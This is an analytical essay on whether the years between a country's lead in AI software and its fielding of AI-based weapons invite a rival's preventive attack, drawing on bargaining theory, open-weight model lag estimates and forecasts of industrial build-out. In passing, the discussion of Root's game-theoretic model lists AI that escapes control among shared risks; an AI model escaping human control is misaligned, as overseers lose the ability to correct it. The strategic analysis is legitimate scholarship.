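# The Lag Between a Lead in AI Software and Fielded Military Power as a Window for Preventive Attack

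## The lag and the claim made about it

A country can gain a lead in artificial intelligence (AI) software within months, but it takes years to build the chips, factories and weapons and train the units that would turn that lead into military strength. Some writers on strategy and on AI think this lag is dangerous because rival states can see what is coming and may still be able to stop it by force. The question belongs partly to the study of AI and partly to a much older literature on preventive war, which is war that a state starts to keep an enemy from growing stronger.

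This simplified timeline, with illustrative durations, shows how the problem arises. In month 0, laboratories in one country (the leader) train models that are clearly better than any abroad at writing software, finding security flaws and designing equipment. By month 6, public tests show the gap and officials in a second country (the rival) are reading about it, but the leader's navy and air force still have the same ships and aircraft as before. In year 1, the leader orders chips and starts building data centres and drone factories. Large-scale production starts in year 3. The first units receive the new weapons in year 5, but the armed forces take until year 7 or 8 to change their training and command procedures enough to fight well with them.

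In month 6 the leader has a software lead. Its models can do more, but the weapons and forces in service are unchanged. In year 8 it has fielded power, which means weapons, sensors, networks and trained units that are usable in war. Two delays separate them. The build-out lag is the time needed to turn a software lead into chips, factories and weapons in quantity. The absorption lag is the time armed forces need to buy, test and learn to trust a new technology and to reorganise around it. It depends on their adoption capacity, meaning the money and organisational flexibility they can devote to the technology. The lags overlap, since a unit can start learning on prototypes.

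The vulnerable side changes over time. In the first year it is the leader, whose advantage depends on model files that a thief could copy and a limited number of data centres, and whose forces have gained nothing new to protect them. This is a window of vulnerability for the leader and a window of opportunity for the rival. During the build-out the leader has more sites to lose, but it also has time for hardening, which means making data centres, models and power supplies more difficult to sabotage or destroy. Once the new weapons are in service, the rival becomes the vulnerable side. This sequence assumes that military advantage requires new hardware. If there is a software-only route, a way to gain military advantage from AI on existing equipment (cyberattack is the obvious candidate), the rival may be in danger by month 6 and the window may scarcely open.

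The United States and China could each be in either role. America leads now, and most of the literature is about a possible Chinese or Russian attack on American facilities. But the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also considers the reverse case. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from developing advanced AI.

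### Striking early, and what nuclear weapons do to the idea

An attack in year 1 of the timeline would be preventive, not pre-emptive. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, reserves pre-emption for cases where the attacker believes that an enemy is about to strike. Its standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. A preventive attacker expects no imminent attack but would rather fight now than later, usually because the military balance is moving against it. RAND gives Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a classic case. International law accepts genuine pre-emption as self-defence but usually does not accept preventive attack. Writers on AI often blur the two. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls a strike on an unfinished AI project "preemptive", but the danger it describes lies in the future, so RAND would class the strike as preventive.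 The US National Security Strategy of 2002 similarly extended the term to cover preventive attacks.

RAND reduces the attacker's decision to two variables: how certain the attacker is that the enemy will strike if left alone, and how much better the attacker would fare by striking first. When another state leads in AI software, its rival might expect to fare far better by acting early, yet be very unsure whether the leader would ever attack. The rival may fear an attack less than a leader strong enough to dictate terms, and the leader cannot reliably promise not to dictate them (a commitment problem in bargaining theory).

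Nuclear weapons complicate the calculation for both parties. A second-strike force is made up of nuclear weapons that can survive a first attack and retaliate, such as missiles on submarines at sea. For such a force to deter an attack, a government must be able and willing to order the retaliation, enough weapons must get through, and the damage must matter to the country that struck first. pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* sets out how each of these conditions could fail. If the country leading in AI has a second-strike force, bombing its data centres is extremely risky, and if its rival has one, the leading country will find it hard to dictate anything, however good its new conventional weapons are. During the Cold War, "window of vulnerability" referred to the fear that a Soviet first strike could destroy almost all of America's silo-based missiles. An article of the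 period in Air & Space Forces Magazine objected that the thesis was exclusively Western and that no Soviet authority supported it. The objection applies to AI too, since the leading country may worry about a window that its rival does not see, and the window can lead to an attack only if the rival sees it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a technological or other lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. He was writing about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches them. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating rivals may be much harder than being able to destroy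 them. For the question of preventive attack, the useful meaning is superiority great enough to impose one's will on every rival, including those with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence could provide this only if it brought a leap in military capability too rapid for others to match and also undermined their ability to retaliate. pimpale adds that an advantage hardly counts as decisive if its holder would never be willing to use it.

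Much of the criticism of Bostrom's idea concerns the lag. The objections that pimpale collects include these: a new weapon may need large amounts of power and slow physical experiments, armed forces may struggle to integrate it, and secrets may leak before it is ready. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, had already taken the argument further in the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's chapter. Christiano noted that war requires heavy investment in personnel and equipment, and that AI looked better suited to production than to fighting. An economically dominant AI firm therefore seemed more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing the world's resources itself. Applied to a state instead of a firm, this argument is close to the claim about the lag.

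### The claim and what would count against it

Stated so that evidence can bear on it, the claim is that a rival is more likely to launch a preventive attack between the time when the leader's software lead becomes visible and the time when the leader fields the resulting weapons than at any time before or after. For that to happen, four conditions have to hold together:

1. The rival sees the lead.
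2. The rival expects the lead to become decisive.
3. The rival can still stop it by force.
4. The rival prefers the risk of war to waiting.

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion by asking when a state could race towards superintelligence without a serious risk of war. They find three such cases: its adversaries do not grasp how important superintelligence is, the project stays secret, or the adversaries think they can win the race themselves. They think secrecy is probably impossible at the scale required. They assume that superintelligence would be decisive and that states are well informed and care most about survival, and they ask what follows for someone who believes this. Their argument does not establish whether real governments believe it.

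The conditions for an attack are also hard to meet at the same time. In month 6 the rival could do the most damage to the leader's plans but has the least reason to be sure they will succeed. By year 5 it can be fairly sure, but the leader has dispersed and hardened what it built, and some of the new weapons may already be guarding it. An attack requires a period when the rival is confident enough and still has the means, and there may be no such period. CNAS divides the approach to AGI into phases, including one in which a single state is on the cusp of AGI and one in which a single state has it, but allows that the phases might blur together if AGI's arrival is "neither discrete nor observable". A rival that cannot tell which phase it is in would have trouble choosing when to attack.

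The claim could turn out false in several ways. Rivals that see a lead, fear it and have the means to attack might nearly always do something else, such as stealing the models, copying them, buying chips or building faster. Attacks might cluster at other times, for instance after the new weapons appear, when fear is greatest. Or force might not work. If copies of a model survive elsewhere and the people who trained it are alive, destroying a data centre could start a war and delay the leader by only a few months. The claim would also be weakened if software alone could quickly turn the lead into military power, since there would be hardly any lag in which to attack. A few years of peace would be much weaker evidence against the claim. The claim is comparative, so it can be true while the chance of attack in any given year stays small, and peace is what one should expect if the rival does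 not yet think the lead will become decisive.

### How large the software lead is now

The relevant lead today is the American lead over China. Most public estimates measure it indirectly by comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed models are American, so the delay between them is a rough proxy for the gap between the countries. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the delay at 93 days on 3 December 2026. This is the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a common index. The delay was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and neither model's score had changed by December. A figure of this kind grows by a day every day until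 someone releases a better open-weight model, and then it drops.

Other snapshots are similarly erratic. Willison (2026) recorded in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that, on 23 October, the new Chinese model scored above three leading American models on a widely used index and below only one. By early December, Raschka placed Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 well ahead of it. Averages are steadier, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a general lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI compares the four-month gap in capability to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

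The gap is wider in cybersecurity, the field with the most direct military use. Barry's Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older Chinese models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Researchers at Anthropic looked at a single ability, building a complete, sophisticated cyber exploit without human help. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had this ability about five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to have it.

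When the frontier moves fast, a lag of months can still mean a large gap in performance. American and British government testers examined Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 in July (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Raschka acknowledges that all such comparisons leave out models that laboratories kept private, which may have reached these scores earlier.

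All of these measure how well models do on tests, and a country could lead on every one without having changed a single ship or brigade. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of another CNAS report, puts the gap at three to twelve months. It describes China's models as already good enough to support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but not widely deployed for that work because of their energy use and slow responses. The scores also don't reflect how many copies of a model each country could run, where the imbalance is much greater. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

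If the software lead stayed at three to seven months while the build-out took several years, the rival would have equivalent software long before the leader had fielded anything based on its own, and would have little reason to go to war over the lead. Katzke and Futerman likewise expect that gradual progress would let other states keep rough parity. The claim therefore holds only if the lead widens, perhaps because AI speeds up AI research or because the rival lacks the chips to follow, or if the rival expects it to widen.

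The evidence for all of this is indirect, because no state has yet turned a software lead in AI into decisive military power and no government has openly gone to war to prevent one from doing so. Bargaining theory can be used to work out when a coming shift in power makes war rational, but the size and speed of the shift have to be estimated separately. Estimates of construction times help show how long the lag would last, but not what a rival would do during it. Records of AI in cyber operations and in combat concern systems much weaker than the claim supposes. Historical cases involve real decisions under real danger, but about fleets, reactors and atomic bombs, which outsiders could count or locate more easily than they can assess an AI model. Participants in war games and surveys respond to roughly the right situation without facing the real stakes. Governments' behavior since the American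 lead appeared is the closest thing to direct evidence, though that lead is only a few months long. Experts who estimate the probability of an attack are mostly reasoning from this same evidence.

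## What bargaining theory predicts about an attack during the lag

War is hard to explain if governments are rational, because fighting destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them. Suppose two states dispute something worth 10. One would win a war over it with probability 0.6, and each would lose 1 from the fighting, whoever won. War is then worth 5 to the stronger state (0.6 × 10, less 1) and 3 to the weaker. Any settlement that gives the stronger state between 5 and 7 is better for both than fighting, and both can work this out beforehand. To explain a war, we therefore have to explain why the two states didn't settle.

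Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that any account of war between rational states must explain why they did not reach a bargain that both preferred to war. Most of the usual explanations fail this test. No world government exists to stop an attacker, and the attacker may expect to gain more than it loses, but neither fact explains why the two sides did not settle. The argument for preventive war, as usually stated, also fails, because a rising state wants to avoid war while it is still weak and should therefore be willing to make concessions to its worried neighbour to keep the peace.

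Fearon found two mechanisms that can stop rational states from reaching a bargain they both prefer to war. In the first, states have private information about their own strength or resolve and reasons to bluff about it. In the second, called a commitment problem, at least one state would have an incentive to break the deal later. Fearon argued that preventive war between rational states comes from the commitment problem. For AI, the promise at issue is that the leader won't dictate terms once its new weapons are in service.

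In this argument, the two governments can agree on every estimate and still fight. Fearon writes that the declining state, here the rival, attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept". The rival need not misjudge the leader, think it especially aggressive, or expect it to attack.

Fearon's main illustration is 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for peace, but German leaders knew that it would push harder there anyway once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this logic made them much more willing to risk war in a crisis that had other causes, not that it produced the First World War by itself. A preventive motive over AI might well work in the same way.

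Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that such a situation turns into war when the shift in power is large and rapid. Specifically, what the rising state could secure by force must increase in a single period by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. An imbalance of power alone does not have this effect, because a weak state that expects to stay equally weak gains nothing by fighting this year instead of next.

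### Adding a delay

In Fearon's simplest model, the shift in power happens in the next period. The lag between a software lead and fielded power may last years, so the following illustration, which uses invented numbers, adds a delay of L years.

The two states dispute a stake worth 1 a year. Each year counts for 0.9 of the year before, which makes the future stream worth 10. If they fight, the winner keeps the stake for good. The rival would win with probability 0.6 now but only 0.2 after the leader's build-out, and it would lose 1 by fighting whether or not it won. War is therefore worth 5 to the rival now and 1 after the build-out. The rival can't expect more than 1 from peace after the build-out either, because the leader will offer just enough to avoid a fight.

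To buy peace, the leader can at most hand over the whole stake every year until the shift. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) sets the same limit on what a rising state can offer. Counting the 1 that the rival gets afterwards, the package is worth 10 − 9 × 0.9^L, where L is the lag in years. For a one-year lag that is 1.9, far less than the 5 the rival would get from attacking. (Fearon's condition for war, δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², gives the same answer. Here δ is the discount factor, p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, and c is the other side's cost of war. The left side is 0.32 and the right side is 0.01.) A five-year lag raises the package to 4.69, which is still not enough, and a six-year lag raises it to 5.22, so the leader can buy peace at the outset only if the lag is at least six years.

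The threshold depends on how the two sides would bargain after the shift. Under Powell's general condition, the leader can promise the rival everything beyond what the leader could secure for itself by fighting, which is more than Fearon's model allows. If the leader's loss from war is also 1, it could leave the rival as much as 3 after the shift, and a lag of four years would be enough.

But a peace bought at the outset may not last. Suppose an attack stays equally effective throughout the lag. If the rival waits a year and then attacks, it gets whatever the leader pays it this year plus 4.5 (0.9 × 5). Attacking now is worth 5, so the rival waits whenever it receives more than 0.5 a year. It makes the same calculation each year until only one year is left. The leader's best offer is then worth 1.9, war is still worth 5, and the rival strikes at the last workable moment. A longer lag only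 postpones the attack. The six-year threshold would matter if the rival had to attack at once or never, or if it could bind itself not to attack later.

If hardening will cut the rival's chance of success to 0.5 next year, a war then will be worth 4 to the rival. Even if the leader hands over the whole stake this year, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, which is less than war is worth now, so the rival strikes. A long lag does not make a bargain possible, because the leader will face a weaker threat next year and will concede less. The leader's commitment problem therefore begins well before its new weapons arrive.

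A slow decline is much safer than a sudden one. If the rival's chance of winning a war fell from 0.6 to 0.2 in equal steps over eight years, the leader could prevent an attack every year by making concessions. Over seven years, the steps would be slightly larger and the rival would attack at the start. The threshold for an attack at the start is about 5.6 percentage points a year with these numbers. This figure is only illustrative, but it shows that the pace of the decline matters at least as much as its eventual size.

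A high enough cost of war deters the rival from attacking even when L is 1. If war costs the rival more than 5, half the value of everything in dispute, attacking now is worth less than 1, and the leader can match that by conceding the stake for a single year. (Fearon's formula stops applying at costs this high because the rival's share after the shift cannot fall below zero.) Nuclear retaliation could easily push the cost above 5, so the prediction depends heavily on whether the rival believes the leader would retaliate.

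The theory therefore predicts that the danger comes at the last moment when an attack would still work, which need not be when the lead is most visible. In the earlier timeline, the first units receive new weapons in year 5. If the leader's data centres and factories stay exposed throughout, a calculating rival would wait until about year 4, meanwhile extracting concessions and trying to catch up. If the leader can copy its models to protected sites within a few months, the rival has to decide almost as soon as it sees the lead. If the models let the leader block an attack from the start, the last chance for a successful attack has passed before the rival knows about it. All three dates could fall within what people call the window, but they require quite different warnings.

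War in these models settles the dispute for good, whereas an attack on data centres might only buy time. Suppose the rival, in its last year before the shift, receives 0.6 a year and will get the equivalent of 0.1 a year afterwards. Each year of delay then preserves 0.5. After discounting, a one-year delay is worth 0.45 to the rival, a two-year delay about 0.86 and a three-year delay about 1.22, so a raid that costs 1 makes sense only if it sets the leader back by at least three years. Bas and Coe mention limited attacks but set them aside, because the choice between a raid and a full war depends on which is more cost-effective. That choice is crucial for AI, because a rival that could gain only a few months has a much weaker motive to attack than in the basic model.

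### Hidden progress and bad estimates

The leader chooses whether to order the chips and build the factories, although the discussion so far has treated the shift in power as arriving on a fixed schedule. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power result from military investments of this kind. They conclude that peace prevails when the investment is perfectly transparent, because the rival would see it and attack, so the leader doesn't make it.

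This follows from the earlier numbers if war costs the leader 1 as well. The leader keeps 5 if it leaves the balance alone and gives the rival 0.5 a year. If it builds and the rival attacks at once, it can expect only 3. But if it can finish within a year without the rival noticing, building is worth 8.6, so the leader will try this if it thinks the chance of discovery is below about 64%. The rival can make the same calculation, and Debs and Monteiro conclude that when investments can go undetected, states may strike even without conclusive evidence that the other side is arming.

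AI does not fit this picture neatly. Outsiders can see data centres and factories more easily than they can judge the models running in them. More important, the leader has commercial reasons to build. A government might give up a secret weapons plant to avoid war, but if it gave up most of its AI industry it would lose far more than a military advantage. The threat of attack that keeps the peace in Debs and Monteiro's transparent case would have to outweigh the commercial profits as well as the military advantage.

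Bas and Coe model a different kind of uncertainty, in which a state knows that its adversary is trying to acquire a new military technology but not when it will succeed. The adversary has some chance of success in each period, and in one version of the model that chance grows as the work progresses. The threatened state puts off war, and the damage it would do, while success looks remote, and becomes more inclined to attack as success draws near. But the adversary may succeed early, before the waiting state has acted to prevent it.

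Under this kind of uncertainty, the last workable moment to attack depends on how likely the rival thinks the shift is. With the earlier numbers, if the leader concedes the whole stake each year and the attack stays equally effective, the rival should strike once it puts the chance of the shift arriving within a year above about 14%. If it receives only 0.6 a year, the threshold drops to about 3%. These thresholds are low because the rival loses so little by fighting in the example, but they suggest how little certainty a rival might need if it thought the losses bearable.

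In Bas and Coe's model, secrecy helps the state developing the weapon and surveillance helps the would-be attacker, which can watch every step, wait until its rival is certain to succeed, and strike just before it does. Transparency can therefore bring on an attack. In Debs and Monteiro's model, transparency keeps the peace because a state that knows it is being watched can decline to arm. Bas and Coe treat the spread of the technology as outside either side's control, because they assume that it is worth acquiring and that arms-control agreements are unenforceable. Which model fits AI better depends largely on whether the leader's government could stop the build-out if it wanted to.

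Bas and Coe find that the danger of war peaks when one side has the new weapon and the other does not, but only under certain conditions. War can also break out before either side has the weapon, if one of them is much more likely to get it or if both expect a war once somebody does. They cite the Six-Day War of 1967, fought while Israel was still working towards a nuclear weapon, although they acknowledge that the historical work linking the two is controversial. Their example of war after a weapon has arrived is the Musket Wars in nineteenth-century New Zealand, in which Maori tribes that had just acquired guns attacked tribes that had none, partly, they argue, to stop them from catching up. For AI, this would mean that the leader, once armed, could also have a motive to attack preventively.

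Real governments would also have trouble recognising the last moment. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, doubts that intelligence about another country's AI progress could be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and adds that there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A nuclear programme has recognisable steps, such as producing enough fissile material for a bomb. If AI has nothing comparable, a rival may wait until it is too late, or attack over a benchmark result that meant little.

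Some writers see this confusion as the main danger. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers that differ on this point. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the riskiest time is a prolonged period of ambiguity before AGI, when states can't judge one another's capabilities, intentions or thresholds for action. They assume the worst, arm against it and may strike sooner for fear of facing a stronger adversary later. She therefore thinks a fast and fairly open race could be safer than a slow and secretive one. She also hopes AGI will help governments forecast how a crisis would unfold and so misread each other less.

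Kreps's argument depends on outsiders being able to observe progress through published evaluations, model disclosures and the amount of computing power in use. She acknowledges that developers can conceal or copy code, and that a country that discloses its progress while its competitor does not may put itself at a disadvantage. In the same collection, Miles Brundage objects that speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to outperform people at almost every economically valuable computer task by the end of 2027. If he is right, the ambiguous period will be short whatever governments do.

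Bargaining theory gives a more basic reason to doubt that a faster race would be safer. Kreps describes an information problem, which clearer signals could reduce, but the commitment problem remains even when both sides know everything. A shorter approach to AGI leaves less time in which governments might misread each other, but it also makes the shift in power more abrupt, and Powell's condition identifies abrupt shifts as dangerous. In the illustration, cutting the lag from six years to one reduces the leader's best offer from 5.22 to 1.9. Openness would probably help where the leader can still hold back, but otherwise it lets the rival see when to attack.

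Powell's reading of the 1930s supports this caution. Britain began the decade very unsure of Hitler's aims. As it learned more, especially after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, it became convinced that it faced an opponent it would rather fight than satisfy, so better information made war more likely.

### RAND's models of the race

The RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries that choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI, and it receives a payoff A while the other receives a smaller payoff B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first, but a country that holds back while the other accelerates has a lower chance, x. If either accelerates,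 both payoffs fall by c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control or a conflict between great powers.

The result depends on whether (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected gain from accelerating while the other side holds back, is larger than c, the harm that haste does to both countries. If coming first is worth 10 (A), coming second is worth 2 (B), and a cautious country has a 30% chance (x) of beating a hasty one, the gain is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. If c is below 1.6, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both held back. If c is above 1.6, mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable, and the countries have to coordinate on caution. A country that expects its competitor to accelerate will always want to do the same, so Abraham and colleagues emphasize ways to verify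 restraint.

They also let the race run over many rounds, with a fixed chance that AGI arrives in each. Restraint can then last if each country threatens to accelerate permanently as soon as the other does. It is easiest to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime. They leave a changing probability to later work, but it is fairly clear that as AGI comes to seem close, future rewards and punishments count for less and the temptation to defect grows. This resembles the rival's calculation in its last year before the shift, except that the temptation here is to race rather than to attack.

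In Abraham and colleagues' model, neither country can attack the other, so the model doesn't help predict when an attack would come. It also has no lag, because it combines the benefits of developing AGI, spreading it and adopting it into a single payoff for each country. Abraham and colleagues list this among the model's limitations. The model therefore doesn't distinguish between a country that develops AGI first but takes eight years to field anything and one that fields it immediately.

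Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, comes closer to the question. He models the United States and China as players that can sabotage each other. Cooperation would give both the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome in the basic one-shot game is mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, the option of what he calls a pre-emptive strike, and the possibility that an AGI breakthrough yields "wonder weapons". Each addition makes the competition worse. The two countries might cooperate to limit the spread of the technology under some conditions, but only when he includes accumulating risks that threaten both, such as misuse or AI that escapes control.

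The two studies differ on repetition, which can support restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model but increases instability in Root's. One likely reason is that restraint in a repeated game depends on fear of later punishment, and a country that expects to own a wonder weapon has little to fear. Root's basic result could be evidence for or against war, because a rival that can slow the leader down by sabotage has less need to bomb anything. The model may therefore predict years of covert interference instead of a preventive attack. The payoffs in both models are assumptions, so the models can show what follows if governments see the race in these terms, but not whether they do.

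A costly arms race can also create a motive for war without a shift in power. Powell shows that a state may prefer war to peace if deterring its opponent indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate it. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower feared that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. Eisenhower wondered whether the United States might have a duty to start the war at the best available moment. The same motive could lead to a preventive attack on an AI programme. Such an attack need not happen during the lag between software and weapons, since the costs of an arms race can keep rising long after both sides have fielded what they set out to build.

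### What the theory takes for granted

These models treat each state as a single decision-maker that benefits when the country as a whole does. Powell's model drops that assumption. In one case, a government has an even chance of staying in office if it keeps the peace and a 90% chance if it wins a war. Whoever is in power must leave at least a fifth of the country's resources to the opposition. The country has a 60% chance of winning the war, and fighting would destroy a fifth of what is in dispute. This government prefers war to every settlement its opponent would accept, although a bargain would leave the country as a whole better off. An insecure ruler might therefore attack over AI even when doing so is against the national interest. A ruler who expects to lose office if a raid goes wrong could instead let the last workable chance to attack pass.

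In the leading country, the people who control the software mostly work for companies. Kreps notes that commercial developers' timelines and incentives can differ from those of governments. A president might sincerely offer to slow the build-out but be unable to do it, which makes the commitment problem worse than in a model where one actor both makes the promise and carries it out. Abraham and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that countries guide their firms' choices.

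The models also assume that the leader has something to hand over, but it is hard to say what "the whole stake" would mean between the United States and China. It might include trade terms, disputed territory, access to chips and a share of the profits from AI. If the rival wants to protect its independence, no annual payment looks like a fair exchange. Fearon is sceptical that indivisible stakes explain many wars, because states normally have several issues in play and can make side payments. Powell goes further and argues that even a truly indivisible prize leaves room for a bargain. Two states could award it by a lottery with the same odds as the war and avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser would have a strong incentive to ignore the result, so the problem is again one of commitment.

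Fearon points out that a rising state can have an incentive to limit its new strength or transfer part of it, since that may save it from attack. He compares this to the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let others make matching gains. For the leader in AI, the equivalent might be sharing chips or models. In Fearon's later work, as Powell describes it, such concessions do not lead to war if each one changes the balance of power only slightly. War becomes a risk when a single concession produces a jump. Powell finds that when war destroys a fixed share of what is in dispute, the jump has to be fairly large before fighting is certain. The leader could probably transfer computing power in small amounts, but it can't release a model that automates weapons design a little at a time, or take it back once the rival has the files.

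The assumption that the odds are known is probably the least realistic. A rival would have to estimate its chances now, its chances after the build-out, the length of the lag and the cost of war, with no experience of a war over AI. Misjudging the cost could change its decision. If war costs 1 and the shift is a year away, the rival in the illustration attacks whenever it thinks its present odds are above 0.29, even if it expects to lose. If war costs 4, it needs odds above 0.5.

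The leader can't simply correct these estimates by revealing what it has. Fearon's example is Japan before its war with Russia in 1904. Japanese leaders knew that their forces were better than the Russians supposed, and showing this might have won them a settlement. But Russia had no reason to believe mere announcements, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. The problem is worse for cyber capabilities, because a state that demonstrates a software flaw gives its opponent a chance to fix it.

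The prediction of an attack also depends on the rival believing that a large shift is coming. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and finds the commitment problem especially severe, since a state with a decisive strategic advantage could break any treaty without fear of punishment. Delaney thinks a state that developed superintelligence alone would be more likely than not to gain such an advantage. One reader replied that the chance is below 10% and that other governments would be sceptical too. Another expected superintelligence to look from abroad like a commercial product whose military uses grow gradually, as those of computers did. A rival with that view would expect to lose a few points of strength a year, and in the illustration it would have no reason to attack.

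*War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, so explaining why a particular war broke out is much like explaining why a coin landed heads. On that view, even a rival with the motive, the means and a closing window might or might not attack, and a single case of restraint would reveal little about how dangerous the window had been.

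## Estimates of how long the physical build-out would take

Applying the bargaining models to AI requires estimates of how long the lag would last and how steeply the balance of power would shift at the end of it. Forethought, a research nonprofit, has published some of the few explicit estimates. As a starting point, its *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) points out that a company can run millions of copies of a powerful model as soon as it is trained, but would still need years to make millions of humanoid robots after perfecting one.

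Improvements also come faster in software than in hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compares three ways AI could speed up its own development. If AI writes better AI software, the main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months. If AI designs better chips, manufacturers have to adapt their plants and then make enough new chips to matter, which takes many months. If AI and robots expand chip production, they have to build new plants, which takes years.

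A software intelligence explosion is a burst of very fast progress that comes from better software alone. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate one. They begin when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and they assume that the computing power available for research never grows after that. The outcome then depends on three quantities:

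- **The initial speed-up.** Their median guess is that software would improve eight times as fast as it did from 2020 to 2024.
- **The return on research, r.** If research effort doubles, software improves by r doublings. When r is above 1, each improvement supplies more than enough extra effort for the next, so progress accelerates. When r is below 1, progress slows again after the initial jump. They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
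- **The room for improvement.** They allow for software to become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before it reaches its limits.

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and acknowledge a good deal of guesswork. The model also assumes nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review. But even a threefold speed-up would change the size of the American lead. If the leader's speed-up began six months before its rival's, the leader would gain about a year and a half of progress at the old pace before the rival's began, without building any new factories.

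### Factories that build factories

In an industrial explosion, robots and factories would make more robots and factories at an increasing rate. Forethought expects this to start later and go more slowly than the software explosion, and it presents its figures as a rough research note. It describes three stages, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots replace them, and eventually microscopic machines do the building. The last stage is too speculative to help date a military build-out.

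Forethought thinks that having AI direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. AI would watch each worker through a phone's camera and microphone, advise them as they worked, and coordinate whole factories. Within a firm, the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so bringing everyone up to their level would raise output by a factor of about 2. The top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, so bringing other firms up to their level would add a factor of 3. Office workers whose jobs AI had taken over could move to manual work, which might double output again. Multiplied together, these factors give 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10.

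This estimate is probably too high. Good firms are productive partly because they employ good workers, so the first two factors overlap, and a former accountant adds little to a factory that has no spare machines or steel. Forethought doesn't say when the gain would come, but thinks it could in principle be quite quick, depending on regulation and how well people adapt. The timing matters because a leader with a third of its rival's output would only need to triple its own to catch up.

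For the robot stage, Forethought estimates how long machines would take to double their number. Its preferred method compares the value of existing physical capital with the value of its annual output. In 2022, US manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note prints "billion" instead of "trillion", which must be a mistake.) If all that output had been new physical capital, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Forethought thinks AI management could cut this by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. Human labour makes up very roughly half the cost of new physical capital, but Forethought expects that running automated factories day and night would more than compensate.

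Its other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and was twice as productive as the average worker would do $240,000 of work a year, so if it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes rented factory space. Robots that doubled every five months would need new factories within weeks, and factories now take one or two years to build. Forethought therefore raises the estimate to between one and two years, then lowers it to about a year or less because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price.

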